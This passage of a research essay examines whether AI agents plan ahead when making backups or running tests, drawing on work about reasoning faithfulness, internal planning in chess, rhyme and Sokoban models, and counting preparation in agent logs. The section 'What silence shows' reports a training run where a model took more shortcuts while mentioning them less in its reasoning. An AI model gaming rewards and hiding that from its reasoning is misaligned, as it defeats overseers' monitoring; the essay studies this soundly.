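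Agent A's result is also limited, because an agent can respond to a plain statement about last night's report from habit, just as it can to a plain warning. The edit shows that the written reason matters, but showing that the agent can work out such reasons for itself still requires a contingency test.

Models sometimes write misleading reasoning even when nobody has tampered with the prompt. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), one sign of this is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. An experimenter could test agents the same way by writing two versions of a task that call for opposite preparations. If the agent prepared the same way in both and wrote a fitting reason each time, those reasons would not explain its choice.

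Models trained to reason at length do better on these tests, though they still aren't entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. The comparison used only exam questions with a hint about which answer would please the user. Since faithfulness also varies with the task, the result is a poor guide to how faithfully an agent explains why it makes backups.

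### What silence shows

An agent that makes a preparation without mentioning any later need may still have had one in view. A training run at Google shows that a model's written reasoning can omit what the model is doing. During the run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this episode to explain why Google avoids applying such penalties to reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

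If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the 100 and about 80 of the 126. Someone who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking.

This run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first run.

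The same reasoning applies to lookahead. Suppose an agent acting from habit doesn't mention a later need in 80% of runs, and an agent that looks ahead doesn't mention it in 11.2%. Silence then lowers the odds of lookahead by a factor of about 7. If training raises the second figure to 36.4%, the factor is only about 2. This example uses Google's percentages only for illustration, and there is no reason to expect preparations to go unmentioned as often as shortcuts. Outsiders seldom know what pressure training put on a model's reasoning, and in this case the developers had applied it by mistake.

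Some models may also be better than others at leaving things out of their written reasoning. Cheng reports that, as of October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still had more control over its written reasoning than any current model, as measured by the CoTControl benchmark.

Changes in model design could also make a plan's absence from written reasoning less informative. *anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI uses a technique called recurrent depth, which can make written reasoning less faithful. Such techniques generally repeat part of the model's internal computation before it produces the next word, so the model can do more work without writing it down. The post adds that nobody had yet seen this cause a problem in practice with Astra, OpenAI's new model.

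### Preparation inside the model

A language model performs a separate round of computation at each word, and later rounds can use the results of earlier ones. Researchers can often predict later words from the model's activity at an earlier word. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possible explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it is likely to help with a later word, even though it doesn't help with the present one. Breadcrumbs are results that the model computes for the present word and that also happen to be useful later.

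Wu and colleagues separated breadcrumbs from pre-caching by changing how models learn. Normally, when a model predicts a word badly, training adjusts the computation at that position and at the earlier positions that fed into it. They removed the adjustment to earlier positions, so training improved each computation only for the prediction at its own position. A model with this "myopic" training can still leave breadcrumbs, because a computation that helps the current prediction may also help later ones. But nothing in its training encourages it to pre-cache, or compute something now because it will help later.

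They first tried this on an artificial task. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n. With probability p, it has to output

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10}),

and otherwise it only has to repeat x_n. Computing sin(10x_n) at position n never helps with the answer there, but it makes the later sums much easier. Wu and colleagues could read this value from the activity of a normally trained model at position n. With p = 0.3, that model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.26.

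The normal model also did far better than the myopic one when p was only 0.01. At that rate, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine, so most of the values the model prepared went unused, like the backup in the column task.

Pre-caching is not lookahead, because the model computes the sine of each number whether or not a later position will need it. It learned to do this because it reduced errors in training. Finding preparation inside the network, like finding a backup in an agent's log, therefore leaves open whether the model predicted a later need or prepared out of habit.

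In ordinary text, pre-caching made little difference to a model with the architecture of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Its prediction error was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could use only the current word scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text. In a family of models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as size increased. Today's agents run on far larger models, which probably pre-cache more.

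The task matters as well as the model's size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's internal activity before each word reveals about the words that follow. In text generated from an artificial grammar, the activity mainly carried information about the next few words. In path-finding problems, where a wrong turn can ruin the rest of the route, the information did not fade steadily for words further ahead.

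### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming is a good test of lookahead in a language model, because the early words of a line restrict which words can end it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

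When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a word that led towards "habit". They also injected features for unrelated words, such as "green" after a line about moonlight, which produced a line about a meadow that ended in "green". In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "green" or "rabbit" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break.

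This meets the definition of lookahead, since a representation of the seventh word affected the choice of the fourth. The suppression experiment is more important than the injection experiment because removing "rabbit" shows that the model was writing towards a target of its own. Injecting a word shows only that it can write towards a target supplied by someone else.

It is less clear how often models plan like this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the features. They chose cases where the method worked, and it gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

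*Where's the Plan?* tested rhyming couplets in three other families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. All three families had information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and it was clearer in larger models. Replacing the activity there showed that only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 depended on it. In the other models, the information could be a by-product of processing the first line, because a model that has just processed "grab it" may represent how those words sound even if it doesn't choose a rhyme until much later.

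### Future moves in chess and Sokoban

Board games allow stricter tests because researchers can work out the best later moves independently. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search. They studied the network without the search, so it chose each move in a single computation. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate.

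To decode the plan, researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts something from a network's internal activity. Given the activity before the first move, the probe identified White's following move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe could not have been solving the puzzles by itself.

They then altered the activity. The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board, so they could replace the activity on a single square with that from a slightly different position. They chose differences that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version, since simple pattern recognition would mostly miss them. They also cut some of the internal links that carry information between squares. If the network originally gave the correct first move a probability of 50%, the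 effects were equivalent to these:

| Change inside the network | Probability of the correct first move |
|---|---|
| Replace activity where White's next move will land (h4 in the example) | Falls to 13% on average |
| Replace activity on the most influential unrelated square | Falls to 37% on average |
| Cut one link from that landing square to where the first move lands | Falls to 18% or less in over a tenth of puzzles |
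| Cut links that trace what the piece could do after landing there | Falls to 18% or less in 60% of puzzles |

The single link is one of about 1.5 million such connections, so general damage to the network can't explain its effect. The last row is the closest to what lookahead requires. In the example, the researchers let the network represent the rook's move to h4 but kept it from using the checkmate that results. Without the checkmate, there was less reason to give up the knight.

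Jenner and colleagues chose positions that reward lookahead and followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

A model can also look ahead and have something else override the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the chess analysis on what it calls forgotten puzzles to find out whether lookahead had failed or been overridden, and concluded that learned priors can override it. An agent might similarly represent the need for a backup but follow a stronger tendency to continue the task, in which case its log would look like that of an agent that had not foreseen the need.

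The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied is more like an agent, because it takes many actions in a row and receives the result of each. They trained probes to predict, for each of the 64 squares, whether and from which direction the player would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction a box would next leave it. Each probe used only 160 adjustable numbers and the activity at one square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing.

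The researchers could steer the network by changing these plans. The plans appeared at about the same stage of training as when the network began to benefit from extra time to compute before moving, which would help little if it only stored fixed responses.

### From one computation to many tool calls

These experiments show lookahead over much shorter spans than the one between an agent running tests at step 3 and using the results at step 9. The chess network looks a few moves ahead in a single computation, and the rhyming model looks about seven words ahead. The agent in the column log may read or write thousands of words between those two steps.

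The distance between steps may not be the main difficulty. A language model produces essentially the same internal activity at each word when it processes the same text again, so a representation formed at step 3 could still be available at step 9 if the scaffold kept the earlier text. An agent can also write its plan down, so it only has to plan internally as far as the next sentence.

A bigger difference is that agents face more uncertainty. In the couplet, Claude wrote every word between the line break and "rabbit" itself, and in the chess puzzles, the opponent usually had an obvious reply. An agent can't know what the tests will show or whether the rename will work, so its plan has to be vague or conditional, such as "if anything fails, compare it with the old list". That kind of plan is harder to decode. We can see in the log whether the agent eventually made the comparison, but it might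 expect to need the old list in a hundred runs and use it in only ten. Training a probe on what happened would mislabel the other ninety as cases with no plan.

Luo and colleagues' measurements in navigation agents also leave this question open, because the information they found was about the best next move. To connect internal activity with a preparatory action, researchers would have to decode from that activity the later situation that makes the action useful.

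### Linking a representation to a preparation

The invented machine could be used for such an experiment. The agent has to load a sample into the red or the blue slot before two operations, each of which may be a swap. The slot the reader measures and the second operation determine where the sample has to be after the first operation. If the reader measures red and the second operation is a swap, the sample has to be in blue at that point.

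The midway slot is a useful target because it doesn't reveal which slot the agent is about to load. The slot to load also depends on the first operation, so across all combinations, the agent loads red half the time for each midway slot. If a probe can read the midway slot from the activity just before loading, it can't simply be detecting the next action.

The probe might instead combine the facts itself. But a linear probe given only the reader's slot and the second operation could get at most three of their four combinations right, so accuracy well above 75% on machines with new names and descriptions would mean that the model had combined the facts.

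The researchers would then alter only the part of the activity that the probe reads, leaving the text unchanged. If the agent uses the midway slot to decide where to load the sample, its choice should follow this pattern:

| Midway slot after the alteration | First operation swaps? | Slot the agent should load |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No | Red |
| Red | Yes | Blue |
| Blue | No | Blue |
| Blue | Yes | Red |

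An alteration that only pushed the agent towards loading red would have the same effect whether or not the first operation swapped. A random alteration of the same size would show how easily any disturbance changes the choice. Adding tool calls between loading and measuring would test whether the effect persists when the two steps are as far apart as they are in real logs.

A negative result would be hard to interpret because the agent could look ahead without representing the required midway slot. It could imagine the sample in red and follow it forwards through both operations, or it could count the swaps and reverse its choice if the total is odd. Each method would need its own probe.

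The agent might also write "the sample has to be in blue after the first operation" before it loads anything. Changing the model's internal activity might then have little effect, because the model could read the answer from its own sentence. The researchers could instead change "blue" to "red" in the sentence and check whether the agent loads the other slot.

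## How often preparatory actions appear

Nobody seems to have published a count of preparatory actions in agents' logs. Researchers have labelled the steps of more than 100,000 runs by software-engineering agents, but the labels give the kind of action, such as reading a file or running a test, and rarely whether a later step used the result. Any single figure for how often agents prepare would therefore be a guess, although the labelled logs offer some partial measures.

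### Choosing a denominator

If 1,000 logged steps contain 40 risky edits and the agent made a backup before 30 of them, backups are 3% of the steps but precede 75% of the risky edits. The 3% helps to estimate how much work goes into backups, but the 75% is more informative about lookahead because an agent can take a precaution only when there is something to guard against. If an agent made four risky edits in 1,000 steps and a backup before every one, backups would be only 0.4% of its steps.

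Coverage alone can't distinguish a careful agent from an indiscriminate one. If the first agent also made backups before 150 of 200 harmless edits, it backed up 75% of the time regardless of risk, as a fixed routine would. A count should therefore include harmless cases too.

Steps are also an unreliable unit, because agents differ in how much they do in one. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) describes a task that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five attempts. Opus averaged 25.4 actions that explored or read files, and Sol averaged 4.6. But Opus also averaged more actions in total, 67.2 against 11.6, so exploring and reading made up a similar share of each model's actions, 38% for Opus and 40% for Sol. Neither comparison shows which model gathered more information, since Sol sometimes printed up to 800 lines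 of a file with one command.

### A counting procedure

An annotator would first mark every opportunity to prepare, including those the agent ignored. For backups, these are the commands that could destroy data the agent couldn't easily recreate, unless a copy already exists. The annotator should judge each one using only the log up to that point.

The next task is to link each action to the later steps that used what it produced. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) automated this for terminal commands in *Credit Where It Matters*. Their program links two commands if the later one reads a file that still contains lines the earlier one wrote. It also links them if the later command repeats a value that the earlier one printed, such as a file path, unless the value was already in the task description.

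Li and colleagues then traced these links back from what each task's automatic checker inspects. In 51 reference solutions to command-line tasks, the median share of commands connected to the checker was 57%. In the 18 solutions with at least five commands, the median was 18%. These solutions came with the benchmark, so the figures don't measure how agents behave.

The program would probably miss the two clearest preparations in the column log. No later command reads the backup, and the agent can compare the old test failures with the new ones in its reasoning without repeating any of them in a command. A person or a language model would have to add these links.

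For each linked action, the annotator records the payoff delay. If the log ends before the preparation is used, the annotator should note this and keep the case. Dropping such cases would exclude every unused precaution and make delays look shorter than they are, since the longest delays are most likely to be cut off when a run reaches its step limit.

The count should exclude preparation that the instructions or the scaffold required. For example, the prompt of SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, includes the instruction "Create a script to reproduce the error and execute it" (quoted in Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026, *Beyond Resolution Rates*). For an agent with this prompt, the annotator should exclude both the script and the opportunity to write it. Excluding only the script would make the agent appear to have missed a chance to prepare.

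Finally, at least two people should annotate the same logs separately. Raw agreement is misleading for links, because most pairs of steps have no link and annotators agree on those easily. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 1,000 pairs as linked, and only 10 of their choices coincide. They agree on 98% of the pairs, but chance alone would give about 96%, so κ is only 0.49.

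Annotators can agree very closely on simpler labels. For *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), five software engineers and two language models sorted 200 steps into exploration, implementation, verification and bookkeeping. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.933. Most disagreements were about files the agent read after an edit, which could have been to check that edit or to prepare the next one. Annotators counting preparatory actions would constantly face that choice, so they would probably agree less.

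### Links between neighbouring steps

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) come closest to labelling how agents use the results of their actions, though their study, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, is one of the smallest. They examined 120 bug-fixing runs, 40 each from RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, with 2,822 steps in total. Exploring files made up 18% of the actions, running tests 20% and generating fixes 23%.

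They also labelled how each result affected the next action. In RepairAgent and OpenHands, about 30% of results supplied information that the next action used. About 65% directly triggered the next action, and 5% to 6% had little or no effect on it.

The 30% covers only uses one step later. Bouzenia and Pradel left out more distant links because they are hard to label consistently. Under their scheme, the early test run in the column log would count as having no influence, since the agent would have made the backup at the next step anyway. They found more "no influence" results in RepairAgent's failed runs (6.5%) than in its successful ones (0.9%). The agent probably ignored most of these results, but the label would also apply to results it used much later.

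### Reading before editing

Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bugs from open-source Python projects. Agents that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks (rank correlation 0.68). One agent running Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step 9.4 on average, while one running the much older Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately.

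This proxy measures when editing starts, so an agent that spent nine steps installing packages would get the same score as one that spent nine steps reading the relevant code. It also doesn't measure whether the agent used anything it had read when making the edit.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the timing for six agents hardly varied with the number of lines in the correct fix. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, waited until about step 9.5 whatever the size of the fix. This looks like a routine, since an agent that looked ahead might read more before a complicated change, but the agent doesn't know the length of the fix in advance, and length is a poor guide to difficulty. Twelve of the tasks that all 19 agents failed had fixes that changed ten lines or fewer.

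Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, come closer to checking whether later steps used earlier ones. They ran five combinations of model and scaffold on the same 500 tasks and kept all 2,500 logs, including those of runs that failed or timed out. One of their measures flags a run if the agent reads code at least five times and at least four of the files never appear in a later implementation step. It flagged 38.4% of successful runs and 47.2% of failed ones.

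A file can be useful without appearing in a later implementation step. For example, an agent might read one file to learn how a function behaves and then edit another file that calls the function. The agent may also have read files that didn't help in some of the other 61.6% of successful runs, because a run with fewer than five reads can't be flagged.

Agents may do some early reading without planning a later edit. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, analysed 499 runs in which agents had to find the files relevant to a reported problem. The best predictor of an agent's next action was which file paths had just appeared in a tool's output. An agent that only follows up its latest result would produce this pattern, but an agent with a plan also has reason to open a file it has just found.

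### Reproducing a bug and running tests first

*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) counted how often five agents wrote a script to reproduce the bug. Agentless, AutoCodeRover and MASAI did so on every or nearly every task because their scaffolds include it as a fixed stage. SWE-agent, which leaves more of the decisions to the model, wrote one in 82% to 93% of the tasks for which it produced a patch. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may be out of date.

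These rates overstate preparation. For SWE-agent, Ceka and colleagues counted any new Python file that the agent created and ran, even if it didn't reproduce anything. Across SWE-agent and Agentless, the scripts triggered the reported bug in only 41% to 57% of tasks. Ceka and colleagues also describe SWE-agent and OpenHands as generating tests after the patch, when a script can check the fix but is too late to prepare for it.

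Running the existing tests before a change would be a better proxy, since the old results are hard to recover afterwards. None of these studies reports how often agents do this by choice. Agentless runs the tests before it writes a patch, but its code requires it to. Ceka and colleagues found that agents with more freedom tended to run such tests during or after patching.

The usual labels don't distinguish preparatory test runs from other test runs. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* classes every test run as verification, as do Sahoo and colleagues. The test runs at steps 3 and 8 of the column log would therefore get the same label, although only the run at step 3 was preparatory. Researchers could separate them by checking whether a run came before the first edit.

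There isn't even a proxy for how often agents make backups. Badertdinov and Golubev's parser sorts actions into ten categories, none of them for saving state. It would probably record a backup as file creation or as "other".

### Newer models and higher effort

The broadest comparison across model generations also comes from Badertdinov and Golubev, who analysed 143,209 runs by 125 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. For one part of the study, they compared successive models in the same scaffold on 110 tasks from spring 2026:

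| Model | Actions per run | Share of actions that read files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 30.3% |

The share of actions spent reading doesn't rise or fall steadily in either model family. GPT-5.6 Sol took about half as many actions as GPT-5.4, so it must have opened files roughly half as often, but newer models also select and combine what they read differently. The table includes reading at any point in the run, so it can't show whether newer models read more before they edit.

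Badertdinov and Golubev also varied how much reasoning Claude Opus 4.8 did. Between the lowest and highest settings they compared, the number of actions that explored or read files rose from 14.4 to 27.1 per run. Runs also became longer overall, and the share of such actions rose only from 46% to 50%, so the increase may not reflect more thought about later steps. The largest change was in how often the agent inspected its changes after its last counted edit, which rose from 12.7% to 66.8% of runs.

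In cases where at least five of six language models gave an action the same type, the parser's label matched theirs 82.4% of the time. That test covered single actions, but a count of preparations would depend on parsing sequences, and nobody has validated the parser on those.

### How logs and judges can bias the count

Measuring how often an agent prepares from successful runs alone can give the wrong rate. If an agent prepares in 60% of its successful runs and 40% of its failed runs, and half its runs succeed, the true rate is 50%, but the successful runs alone give 60%. Some methods, such as the replay test that Wen and colleagues used, work only on successful runs.

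Filters on length could matter even more. *SWE-Critix* (2026), a paper on training models to judge agents' runs, starts from a public collection of 258,000 logs and discards the 16% that exceed 64,000 tokens or contain no patch. This is reasonable for its purpose, but a count based on the remaining logs would miss many of the longest runs, where the delay between a preparatory action and its use can be greatest.

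Agents have more to find out and guard against on difficult tasks, and they also fail them more often. In Shu and colleagues' data, the measure of unused reading flagged 32.3% of runs on easy tasks, 44.5% on medium ones and 56.0% on hard ones. If it had flagged successful and failed runs equally often at each level of difficulty, it would have flagged 39.5% of all successful runs and 44.1% of all failed ones. The actual rates were 38.4% and 47.2%, so difficulty could explain about half of the gap, and perhaps more, since three levels are a crude measure of difficulty.

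The scaffold also affects the count. In Shu and colleagues' study, the median run of Claude Opus 4.6 had 27 steps in Claude Code and 17 in OpenCode, another scaffold. Log formats differ too. Claude Code may split one model response across several entries, so a researcher who counts raw entries could get a different rate for identical behaviour.

Using models as judges introduces hindsight bias. He and colleagues asked models to identify the steps responsible for an outcome and varied how much of the log they could see. The judges systematically shifted the blame when later steps were visible. The experiment concerned blame, but credit for foresight seems open to the same error. A judge may call a backup made at step 4 far-sighted if it sees the agent restore it at step 30, but wasteful if nothing goes wrong. Judging the choice from the earlier text alone and searching for later uses separately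 would avoid this.

### Does preparation cause success?

A correlation between preparation and success can come from the task or from the model. Mehtiyev and Assunção give an example using run length. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and fail them more often, which made length look like a sign of failure.

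The correlation between late editing and success has a similar weakness because it compares whole agents. Stronger models may both read first and write better fixes, even if the reading doesn't improve the fixes. Agents that spent more of their steps on validation also solved more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.50. But when Chen, Peng and colleagues changed the prompts to make agents write more or fewer tests, the number of solved tasks hardly changed. Writing tests is only one part of validation, but this result is a reason to distrust the correlation.

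An experimenter can get better evidence by rerunning the agent many times from just before an opportunity to prepare, then comparing the runs in which it prepares with those in which it doesn't. Every run starts from the same point, so difficulty can't explain a difference in success. But the agent writes new reasoning each time, and unusually good reasoning might lead it both to prepare and to fix the bug.

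The experimenter can remove that confusion by forcing the action. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces one action in a run, lets the agent continue five times, and compares the success rate with that of five continuations that replay the original action. The replays are necessary because changing one step also makes the agent redo every later random choice (*Causal Agent Replay*, 2026), so a lucky second attempt would otherwise look like a benefit of the new action.

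Forcing the agent to take another sensible action, such as starting the rename immediately, is more reliable than deleting the preparation because it keeps the run coherent. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deletion because it puts the agent in a situation that wouldn't normally arise. For instance, the agent's text might still mention test results that no longer appear anywhere.

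With five continuations on each side, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 32 percentage points, so a single comparison can detect only a very large effect. He et al. also found the effects of individual steps too weak to locate within a practical budget. Averaging over 100 opportunities would take 1,000 continuations and reduce the error from sampling them to about 3 points. That could show whether early test runs help on average, but not whether a particular one did.

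### Public logs that could support a count

Several collections are large enough for the procedure. Mehtiyev and Assunção took their runs from the public submissions to SWE-bench, as did *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), which compares successes with failures. *SWE-Critix* uses CoderForge-Preview. *AgentPProf* (2026) describes CodeTraceBench, in which people have divided the logs into stages. For ordinary use, *AgentLogs* (2026) covers GitHub's cloud agents, and *SWE-chat* (2026) covers sessions that developers agreed to share.

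| Collection | Contents | Main limit for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench submissions | 9,374 runs in Mehtiyev and Assunção's sample, with 19 agents on the same 500 tasks | One run per agent and task |
| SWE-rebench leaderboard | Logs from Badertdinov and Golubev's study, usually with five runs per task | Labels cover single actions |
| CoderForge-Preview | 155,000 successful and 103,000 failed runs on 51,000 issues | One model and one scaffold |
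| AgentLens-Bench | 1,136 successful and 679 failed runs on 47 tasks | Only tasks with at least five successes |
| CodeTraceBench | 405 runs with 20,866 operations in 2,948 stages | Stages don't show which step used which result |
| AgentLogs | 635,886 sessions, with prompts, reasoning and tool calls | Tasks differ from one session to the next |
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions with 2 million tool calls | Early adopters, who also steer the agent as it works |

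AgentLogs seems the best source for estimating how often agents take preparatory actions in ordinary use, because it includes failed sessions and didn't depend on developers opting in. Annotators could also use its prompts to exclude many preparations that someone had requested. But it covers only popular public repositories, where a mistake may be easier to undo than in a company's live database.

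CoderForge-Preview is better suited to comparing runs that prepared with runs that didn't. It averages about five runs per issue, all with the same model and scaffold, so a researcher could compare runs without differences in issue, model or scaffold affecting success. Chance differences in the agent's reasoning could still affect it, and only forced reruns could rule those out.
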